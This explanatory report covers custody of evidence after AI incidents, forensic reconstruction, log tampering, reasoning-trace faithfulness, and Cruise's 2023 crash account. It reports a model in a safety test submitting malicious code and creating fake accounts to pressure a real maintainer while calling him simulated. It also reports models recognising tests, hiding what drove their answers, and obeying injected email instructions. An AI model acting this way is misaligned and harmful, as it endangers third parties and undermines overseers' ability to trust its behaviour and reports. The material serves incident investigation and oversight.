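# Who controls the evidence after an AI system causes harm

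## What records an AI system leaves and who holds them

An AI system that causes harm usually leaves records, such as video from a car's cameras, the text of a conversation, or a list of the commands a program ran. Anyone who wants to know what went wrong needs those records, and in most cases the company that built the system controls them.

Large airliners carry two recorders, one for cockpit sound and one for readings such as altitude and airspeed. After an accident, both go to the Washington headquarters of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the public agency that investigates transport accidents, as the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* explains. When an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft, the plane's recorders reached the NTSB's laboratories within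 days, according to the Irish Examiner's *Washington plane crash* (2025). By contrast, a chatbot's log stays on the servers of the company whose chatbot may be at fault, and a crashed Tesla sends its data to Tesla.

A federal regulation, *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* in the eCFR, requires the airline to preserve the recorders and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody, and to keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the NTSB allows otherwise. A companion regulation, *Access to and release of wreckage, records, mail, and cargo* on CustomsMobile, gives access only to people whom the NTSB's lead investigator authorises. The manufacturer usually has a seat on the committee that transcribes the cockpit recording, along with the airline, the regulators and the pilots' union, but the NTSB holds the recording.

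An AI system's records are scattered among several parties. The developer is the company that builds the system or the product containing it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank. A cloud provider may rent out the computers it runs on. The user and the victim, who are often different people, may also have a few records. Custody means physical or technical control over a record, regardless of who legally owns it.

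### The kinds of record and their usual holders

Sensor footage is the video, radar or other readings that a vehicle or robot collects. It starts out on the machine, so the owner of a wrecked car has physical custody of whatever the car stored. The car also keeps event logs, which are automatic, time-ordered records of what the system received and did. Most cars also have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed and braking data around a crash.

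The manufacturer often has the more convenient copy of a car's crash data. Philip Koopman, an engineer and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who reviews self-driving software, described Tesla's arrangement at a webinar covered in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). After a crash, the car sends Tesla operating data over a mobile link, including whether Autopilot was on and whether the driver braked or steered. A fuller set stays on a small memory card behind the dashboard, in a proprietary format that makes it hard to extract. A pedestrian hit by the car has neither copy, and the owner may not keep the card for long, because insurers write off badly damaged cars and sell them for salvage. Mike Nelson, a lawyer at the same webinar, had seen parts of one such car end up all over North America.

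The chatbot's developer holds the conversation logs, though the user often decides how long they exist. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or a workspace policy removes it. A deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it for the user. OpenAI schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days unless security or legal obligations require the company to keep it longer.

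Many business customers reach the model through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another company's model. OpenAI logs API prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can choose "zero data retention", under which OpenAI generally stores none of that content. The deployer then holds the only log, if it kept one. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes a planned option in which OpenAI would store the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. OpenAI could not read that content, so an investigator would have to go to the customer, such as a bank or hospital.

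A model trace is the full record of one run of an AI model: its instructions, inputs, outputs, tool use and any written reasoning. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, browsing or making purchases. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want logs from every component, including the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts and filters its outputs. These records may be split among several parties. Outside services that the agent calls keep data under their own policies, and the user may be the only one who knows which accounts and permissions the agent had. Some evidence is also short-lived. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that text an attacker slipped into an agent's input may be gone after the incident.

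A reasoning trace is the text a model writes as it thinks before acting. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for software developers, says that customers never receive the raw trace. They get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that only Anthropic's servers decrypt. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the security blogger Patrick McCanna reports opening the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had saved on his disk and finding a 600-character string where he expected the reasoning. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud get the same encrypted field, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. A deployer can therefore save the full reasoning but not read it, so in practice Anthropic keeps custody of this evidence.

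Model versions are the trained models themselves, with their settings. The developer normally has sole custody, unless it has published the model for others to download. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that a developer may silently update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation. That rules out a faithful replay, in which investigators run the same version again on the recorded inputs. The two researchers illustrate the split in custody with an invented case, a financial firm whose bought-in AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product:

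| Investigating party | What it can collect |
|---|---|
| The firm (deployer) | Prompts, customer history, logs, tool calls and policy checks |
| The model's developer | The trained model, the data used to adjust it and the training settings |
| An outside regulator | The harmful outputs that people reported, plus whatever the firm hands over |

If poisoned training data caused the behaviour, only the developer can show this directly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that would best explain an incident is often the hardest for the people first affected to get.

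Internal messages are the emails, chats and test reports in which staff discuss a fault, before or after the harm. The company keeps them in its own accounts, perhaps on a cloud provider's machines, and a victim usually doesn't know they exist. They can matter as much as any technical log because they show what people knew.

### Why developers hold records closely

Privacy is the reason developers give most often, and it's a good one. People tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read, and most of the people in a company's logs have nothing to do with any given lawsuit. When The New York Times and other plaintiffs obtained a court order that made OpenAI keep even deleted chats, the company's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under that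 order ended on 26 September 2025.

Security is another reason to keep fewer logs, because stored logs can be stolen. Storage also costs money, and an agent that works for hours produces a lot to store. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes a trade-off between forensic value, cost and data-protection rules, and adds that researchers have yet to examine it in depth. Trade secrets are also a concern, because a competitor would find it useful to have documentation of how a company trained its model, or the code around it. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for withholding raw reasoning, but doesn't elaborate on the page where it says this.

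Privacy, security and cost are reasons to delete records early, while trade secrets are a reason to restrict who sees them, so an investigator who promises confidentiality could still be given access. As a compromise on deletion, Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending that period when an incident needs investigation, and setting a longer one from the start for agents that handle money or have access to people's accounts.

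One reason to distrust a developer's investigation of its own product is that the developer, despite having the best data, also has the most to lose from the findings. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it after outside researchers reported it. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would show why the assistant obeyed the email, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the fix is adequate.

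Even an honest company can hand over an incomplete log without knowing it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines the common claim that every external action an agent takes is logged. To check this, an auditor needs an independent record, kept at a point that every relevant action must pass through, and has to confirm that each entry in the log appears in that record and vice versa. Even a perfect match would not rule out an action that bypassed both. If the developer keeps the only record, an outsider can't do this check.

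### How evidence leaves the developer's hands

There are five routes, and most of the cases in the following sections involve more than one.

- Voluntary disclosure: the developer publishes or hands over what it chooses to.
- Mandatory reports: a law requires the company to notify an authority, as Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does for serious incidents involving high-risk systems.
- Discovery: in a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant records.
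- Orders or searches by an authority: a public body demands the records or takes them, as the NTSB does with flight recorders.
- Extraction by outsiders: someone recovers the data from a device or copy outside the developer's control, such as the memory card in a wrecked Tesla.

Voluntary disclosure gives outsiders the least evidence. Public databases of AI incidents depend on news stories and volunteered reports. Ezell and colleagues found that these databases lack the activity logs and system details needed to identify an incident's cause.

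Discovery reaches much further, including internal messages, but somebody has to sue first. If a company refuses a request, the other side must try to resolve the dispute with it directly before asking the judge to compel an answer. The judge must treat an evasive or incomplete answer as no answer, according to the full rule text in *Rule 37*, a page from EDRM, a group that works on electronic evidence. The judge can also issue a protective order limiting who may see the records, which is the usual way to address concerns about trade secrets and privacy. Under such an order, the plaintiff's lawyers and experts may see evidence that never becomes public.

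### When the records are gone

None of these routes helps if nobody kept the record. In the United States, a party must preserve relevant records once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. To decide when that duty began, a judge considers how far the party had notice that litigation was likely and that the information would matter. A letter from an injured person's lawyer plainly gives notice, but it is less clear whether an automatic crash report sent to a manufacturer's server does.

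Spoliation is the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. If a company routinely erases its AI logs after 30 days and has no reason to expect a lawsuit until day 40, it has probably not committed spoliation, even though it destroyed the evidence. Once it has reason to expect a lawsuit, it may have to interrupt its routine deletion.

In federal courts, part (e) of *Rule 37. Failure to Make Disclosures or to Cooperate in Discovery; Sanctions*, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, sets the consequences for losing electronic records. Its present form took effect on 1 December 2015. It applies only if a party had a duty to preserve the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it through more discovery. According to the official note, reasonable steps need not be perfect, and judges should take cost into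 account. Under the same note, breaking another retention requirement, such as a statute or the company's own policy, does not by itself prove a failure under this rule. A company that breaks an AI law by not keeping logs has therefore not necessarily failed under Rule 37(e).

The judge's options depend on why the information disappeared. If the loss harmed the other side's case, which lawyers call prejudice, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", even if no one acted with bad intent. The judge might exclude evidence that the lost records could have contradicted, or let the parties tell the jury about the loss.

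The judge may impose the harsher measures only after finding that a party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then tell the jury that it may or must presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, which is called an adverse inference, or may end the case against that party. In *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland wrote, "Negligent or even grossly negligent behavior will not suffice."

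Before 2015, federal courts disagreed about whether negligence in losing evidence was enough for an adverse inference. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes the new rule as setting a uniform standard. The drafters reasoned that someone who destroys evidence on purpose probably expected it to hurt their case, while evidence lost by accident could have helped either side.

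That reasoning seems right, but it makes the adverse inference hard for an injured person to get. They have to show what people inside the company intended when the logs disappeared, and the best evidence of that is likely to be in the company's internal messages, which the company also holds.

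## What investigators need to reconstruct an AI failure

Investigators with access to the records still have to work out what the system did, why, and which part was at fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide this work into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. Analysis includes attribution, which means tying the behaviour to a cause.

They argue that an investigator's access matters more than the type of AI system, and describe three levels of access. Full ("white-box") access includes the trained model, its training data and its settings. Partial ("grey-box") access covers the logs, prompts and tool records of a system in use, but not the model itself. "Black-box" access covers only the system's inputs and outputs. In practice, access is often mixed. For example, an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the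 user's text.

### Collecting evidence before it disappears

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an "order of volatility," copying a machine's memory before its disks because memory is lost sooner. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent for AI systems, starting with the evidence that disappears fastest.

| Order | Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's intermediate calculations, in the memory of the AI chips | Overwritten within or between requests; recovery usually needs equipment set up beforehand |
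| 2 | The context window: the full text the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | Usually lost with the request unless the serving software logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Lost unless someone was already capturing them |
| 4 | The running state of the server and the agent software | Recoverable in principle, though current tools read it poorly |
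| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Usually recoverable, if anyone turned logging on |
| 6 | The retrieval store: the documents a system searches for material to add to its prompts | Changes as people add, remove or re-index documents |
| 7 | Saved agent traces and the agent's long-term memory | Recoverable where the agent software saves them |
| 8 | The trained model | Stable, but out of reach for anyone who doesn't hold it |
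| 9 | Training data and the history of how the developer made the model | The most stable, and usually still with the developer |

Their rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if something more durable would explain more. But whether the evidence in the top three rows is available at all depends on a decision made before the incident, because investigators cannot recover a prompt that the software discarded a second after using it.

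The order is a proposal that nobody has yet tested across real investigations, and the middle of it is debatable. For example, a log kept for 30 days will outlast the contents of a retrieval store that staff edit every afternoon, so an investigator who arrives on the second day should probably copy the store first.

When the main copy of a record is gone, other copies may survive. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogue the traces that an AI system leaves, from planning to use, and where to look for them. An outside company that collected or bought data about users' behaviour may still have it. Contractors who labelled the training data may still have traces of that work. If the developer rented computers for training, there should be contracts, payments and usage logs. Staeves and colleagues don't put the stages of a system's life in order, because an investigator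 who assumes that a fault arose at one stage may not search the others.

### What each level of access can establish

Preservation means keeping the evidence in a state that others can trust, with a record of everyone who handled it. This is routine for a file that doesn't change, such as a trained model. The investigator makes a forensic copy and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A retrieval store or an agent's memory keeps changing, so the investigator can only take a snapshot, which may differ from what the system was using when it failed.

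In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer preserves the model and the data used to adjust it, then traces the behaviour to poisoned examples using training-data attribution, a set of methods for estimating which training examples most influenced an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade this finding as high confidence. They also warn that such methods are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce.

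The firm has no access to the model, so it aligns its records of prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and policy checks. It finds that the suspicious document in its retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour alone, and that the policy checks ran as configured. This supports a medium-confidence account of how the failure unfolded in the firm's systems. The regulator has only transcripts and a version name, and learns that the developer has since updated the model. It can build a surrogate, an imitation that behaves like the original, and show that the harmful advice was systematic. But it can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in the input the model was given, so it has low confidence in its conclusion.

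The case is simpler than real life in that the developer investigates and finds fault with its own training data. A less candid developer could blame the firm's retrieval store, and the firm would have little evidence to dispute this beyond its own test of the suspicious document.

Investigators also shouldn't assume that the system was attacked. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes includes poisoned data, hidden backdoors, malicious instructions in the input and a swapped model, but also a system that worked as designed and still produced something harmful.

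A developer with full custody can also look for similar incidents. Anthropic did this after four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In those incidents, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned stored transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe, but an outsider can't repeat it without the transcripts.

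### What companies would have to keep

Ezell and colleagues work backwards from the possible causes of an agent's failure to the records that would reveal them. They sort causes into three classes:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent: training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious instructions.
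- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. The label describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

One incident can involve contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors. If an agent follows instructions on a web page and emails private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter is a system factor, and treating the page's text as an order is a cognitive error.

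The records investigators need also fall into three groups. The first is activity logs, which should contain every component's complete inputs and outputs, including the reasoning trace, with timestamps and identifiers that link each entry to a session and a model version. A log of the final answer alone would not show whether the model ignored an error message or the scaffolding never passed it on.

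System documentation should include a change log for each version, covering new training data, new methods and changes to the scaffolding. Even the developer may need this log to understand its own product. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company said that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

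Information about each tool should cover what the agent tried to do with it, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after. For a shopping agent, that state includes the contents of the basket. Screenshots of an agent's browser may leave out relevant information, such as a data-collection policy that the user accepted in an earlier session.

Ezell and colleagues don't expect a public report to include all of this. A redacted log may be enough, with the full version available to investigators on request. In serious cases, they want developers to let investigators work with the model itself, on the developers' premises or through a special interface.

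Zero-data-retention contracts may make a full investigation impossible. Strict eligibility rules for these contracts could reduce some kinds of incident, such as deliberate misuse, but vetting does little to stop an honest bank's AI agent from following instructions in a malicious email. Investigators would then need the bank's own log to be good enough to reconstruct what happened.

### Why the same input may not produce the same failure

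Even a complete log of inputs and outputs leaves out some of what determined the output, such as the model itself, which may have changed since the log was made. Developers often offer customers a fixed version under a fixed name, but customers have little means of checking that the name still refers to the same version.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to check whether a model service has changed. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from 10 providers. They requested one token (a word or fragment of a word) and the probabilities that the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary around an average, and a lasting shift in that average suggests that the service has changed. They detected 37 likely changes.

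The method can't tell whether a change comes from a new model or from new chips or software. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return. Still, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A hospital or bank could run one, but it would have to start before anything goes wrong.

An AI system's behavior can also change without any change to the model. Chauvin and colleagues note that an altered system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An investigator who replayed the users' messages under the corrected prompt would probably have seen nothing wrong. A replay would probably also miss a failure caused by a bad document that someone had since removed from the system's retrieval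 store.

Because developers update and retire models, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. Without it, outsiders have to assume that the model they are examining is the one that caused the harm.

Chance also plays a part. A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. The chance of picking token i is

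P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the safe one scores 3.5 higher than the harmful one. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the harmful one about 3% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 0.1% of the time. An investigator who replays the input at the wrong temperature could therefore badly misjudge how likely the failure was.

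Investigators may not be able to reproduce an output even if they know the temperature and the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the scores shift slightly between identical requests, because a server processes many users' requests together and may send a repeated request to a different chip.

### Replaying a failure

Because of this randomness, a replay has to be a series of runs. Suppose investigators have the right version, settings and inputs, and run them 200 times. The system repeats the harmful action six times, a rate of 3%. Another 200 runs would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the investigators should report a range. With k failures in n runs, p = k/n and z = 1.96 (here a statistical constant), one standard method, the Wilson interval, gives

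(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For six in 200, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

If none of the 200 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence. This is the rate p at which 200 clean runs would occur 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.05. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would fail about 15,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs. A company that tries the input 20 times and reports that it could not reproduce the problem has shown very little, since 20 runs would miss a failure with a true rate of 3% about 54% of the time.

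Replay can also test a suspected cause. Investigators might remove one suspicious document from the retrieved material and run the input another 200 times. If the failures drop from six to zero, the document probably mattered. If it had no effect, all six failures would occur in the runs that included it only about 1.5% of the time. These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the replay matches the original conditions, and the second assumption is usually harder to defend.

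The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, carried out this kind of investigation after one of its own cybersecurity tests. During the test, in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the test.

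In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a summary of its work just before it submitted the code. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A separate program with no internet access made up the responses to the model's commands, so nobody could come to harm. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the 95% interval is about 4% to 30%.

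AISI could do this because it had run the original test, held the transcripts, and had access to the model's full reasoning. It agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers on each side could read unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, the independent evaluator that examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. But Järviniemi and colleagues could only suggest why Mythos 5 behaved this way, because they lacked detailed information about its training.

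A model may also detect that it is in a replay. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstruction because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In a separate set of simulated tests, it described the responses to its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs. If such a model behaves well in a replay, that may only show that it behaves well when it suspects a test.

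### What a tamper-evident log proves

If a company has custody of the log, it could edit the log before handing it over. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), record(i))

H is the function that produces the fingerprint, or hash. If someone changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000, the entry no longer matches its hash, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 401. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing agent records, traces this old technique to work by Haber and Stornetta on timestamping documents.

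Someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute every hash after it, and the log will still look consistent. The remedy is to deposit the latest hash with someone else at regular intervals. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, includes this step because a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparison with an outside copy. Entries written since the last deposit can still be changed without detection.

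The same design eases the conflict between protecting privacy and preserving evidence. Its hashes cover a fingerprint of each entry's content, so investigators can still verify the chain after the operator erases the content. They could then confirm that an event took place and how the system handled it, but they couldn't read what the user wrote.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a recorder of this kind, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an invented example in which an agent's signed, hash-chained log lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. The log's chain still verifies. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that nothing logged, its entry may have gone missing,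 or a person may have sent it from the shared account. Without the gateway's record, nobody checking the log would know to ask about a fourth email.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a real agent program write false records of its own runs, omitting the model's reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in another 14. The program's hash chain verified all 28 records. Records can also be wrong without tampering. When the researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used program, exactly as released, its records omitted some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

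Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. One of the better models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. People, judging by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered records.

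Comparing the record with a second log worked far better. The researchers placed a separate recorder between the agent software and the model, and another where the software acted on the computer. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the second log exactly.

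When a deployer uses a developer's model over the internet, each already holds a record that investigators could use to check part of the other's. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the developer doesn't keep its record. Even when it does, the record covers only what passed between the software and the model, so it can't show what a command did on the deployer's machines.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

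A reasoning trace records text that a model produced before acting. That text may not reflect what drove the action, even though it looks like the most direct evidence of it. Researchers call a trace faithful when it does reflect what drove the action. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that takes part in the model's computation from reasoning that rationalises a result afterwards, and the two can look identical on the page.

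In the usual experiment, researchers add a misleading hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models often didn't, with faithfulness as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a larger version on 12 downloadable models, using hints that included a professor's opinion and a leaked answer. Models gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to in 10,506 cases, and Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

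| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An investigator who had only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases, compared with about one in eight for an investigator who also had the reasoning traces. This strongly supports preserving the traces, and it shows what deployers lose when the developer gives them only a summary or an encrypted copy. But a keyword search is a crude measure, because a trace can mention a professor without revealing that the professor's opinion determined the answer. Young also cites a companion study in which changing only the scoring method shifted measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between reasoning and answers.

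*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, and that on other questions models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent working through a complicated break-in probably depends on its written reasoning more than a model answering a multiple-choice question does. If so, the hint experiments may understate how useful reasoning traces are in the incidents that matter most.

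The AISI investigation shows both the value and the danger of reasoning traces. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the incident without the model's reasoning, but had no clear way to verify it. In the replays, the attack went ahead despite evidence that the maintainer was real. This makes it hard to accept the explanation the trace suggests, that the model honestly mistook the maintainer for a simulated one. The model's reasons were also poor, and its mistakes were all in the same direction. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, which many human programmers use. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the model favoured conclusions that let it finish the task.

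Asking the model about its behaviour afterwards provides even weaker evidence. With the same edited summaries, Mythos 5 often said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person, yet it went ahead when left to continue the task. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models fabricate explanations when asked what influenced an answer, even when the real influence was in their reasoning trace.

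A better approach is to treat the trace as a hypothesis and test it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests changing a step in the reasoning that ought to matter and seeing whether the output changes. Investigators need the original trace and a working copy of the right model version to do this, so they usually need the developer's help too.

### A checklist for the cases

These questions apply to cars and medical devices as well as to chatbots and agents, though an older car has no reasoning trace to examine. Investigators will be unable to answer some of the questions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats "undecidable" as a proper verdict and asks the auditor to name the missing record that would have settled the question.

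- Who had custody of each important record, and did anyone else hold a copy?
- What did the system record automatically, and what had already disappeared when someone first tried to save it?
- When did the company stop its routine deletion, if it did?
- Can anyone identify the exact version, settings and data that the system was using?
- Has anyone replayed the failure, how many times, and with what result?
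- Could outsiders compare the company's records with something the company didn't write?
- Does the explanation depend on the system's own account of its behaviour?
- How did outsiders get access, and what could they still not see?

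## Cruise's account of its San Francisco robotaxi crash, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of Cruise. Cruise was both developer and deployer, so it held nearly all the evidence. The car's recordings survived, and the dispute that followed was over Cruise's account of what they showed.

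Most of what outsiders know comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise submitted the firm's report and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing and driverless passenger services (Cruise, 2024).

### How the car came to drag her

The woman was crossing against the signal and had paused in the left of two lanes when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the right lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her there at nearly 19 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. She had been on the ground in front of it for less than a second. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

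After hitting the pedestrian, the car pulled over because its software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact. The software used its latest tracking of nearby objects to work out where a collision had happened. Just before impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, which stuck out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane.

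The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong. After stopping for less than a tenth of a second, it set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped there only because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it could have gone on for up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

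### What Cruise knew by the next morning

The first clips to reach Cruise ended too early to show the dragging. The car sent three seconds of video immediately and a 14-second clip about three minutes later. The longer clip showed the Nissan throwing the woman into the Cruise car's path. The police could have impounded the car but let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of the 14-second clip, so the full recording went back to a Cruise facility with the car.

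A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise was notified until 6:28, when the car had finished uploading everything else. By then Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, had worked out what happened from data the car had sent to the company's remote assistance centre. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in the incident's chat channel that the car had moved another one or two car lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the woman was under it at the time, and Wood replied, "I believe so". Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

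The leaders also had to decide what to tell the press. Early news stories had blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan, and executives had spent much of the night trying to correct them. Shortly after midnight, the communications team, which didn't yet know about the dragging, had drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The leaders had since learned of the dragging, but they left the company's public statement unchanged and kept the full video from reporters. One employee described them as leaning toward not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner".

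Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon and showing them a 21-second clip, a slowed-down version of the 14-second one. CNBC, ABC News and other outlets repeated the claim. Forbes heard about the dragging from a local politician and asked Cruise about it on 5 October. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the story the next day. The head of communications maintained that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The false line stayed in the company's press materials until 13 October, when an in-house lawyer objected to it.

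### What Cruise showed officials on 3 October

For officials, Cruise staff planned instead to describe the crash in general terms, play the 45-second video and wait for questions. They called this letting the video "speak for itself". The officials came from agencies including the CPUC, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees road safety for the federal government, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars.

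| Time | Audience | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | The mayor's transport adviser | Wood played the video over a poor connection; nobody from Cruise raised the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The video cut out before the car moved again; nobody from Cruise raised the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | The two sides disagree about the video; nobody from Cruise raised the dragging |
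| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | Cruise's caller described the crash without the dragging and showed no video |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly several times; officials saw the car move again and asked about it |

Cruise's conduct in the NHTSA meeting is the hardest to excuse. In the preparatory meeting, according to an employee's notes, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had an answer ready in case the regulators asked about it. When the video failed during the NHTSA meeting, the regulators didn't know to ask about the second movement, and the Cruise staff didn't mention it. A company lawyer wrote to a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it had the full video.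 Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m.

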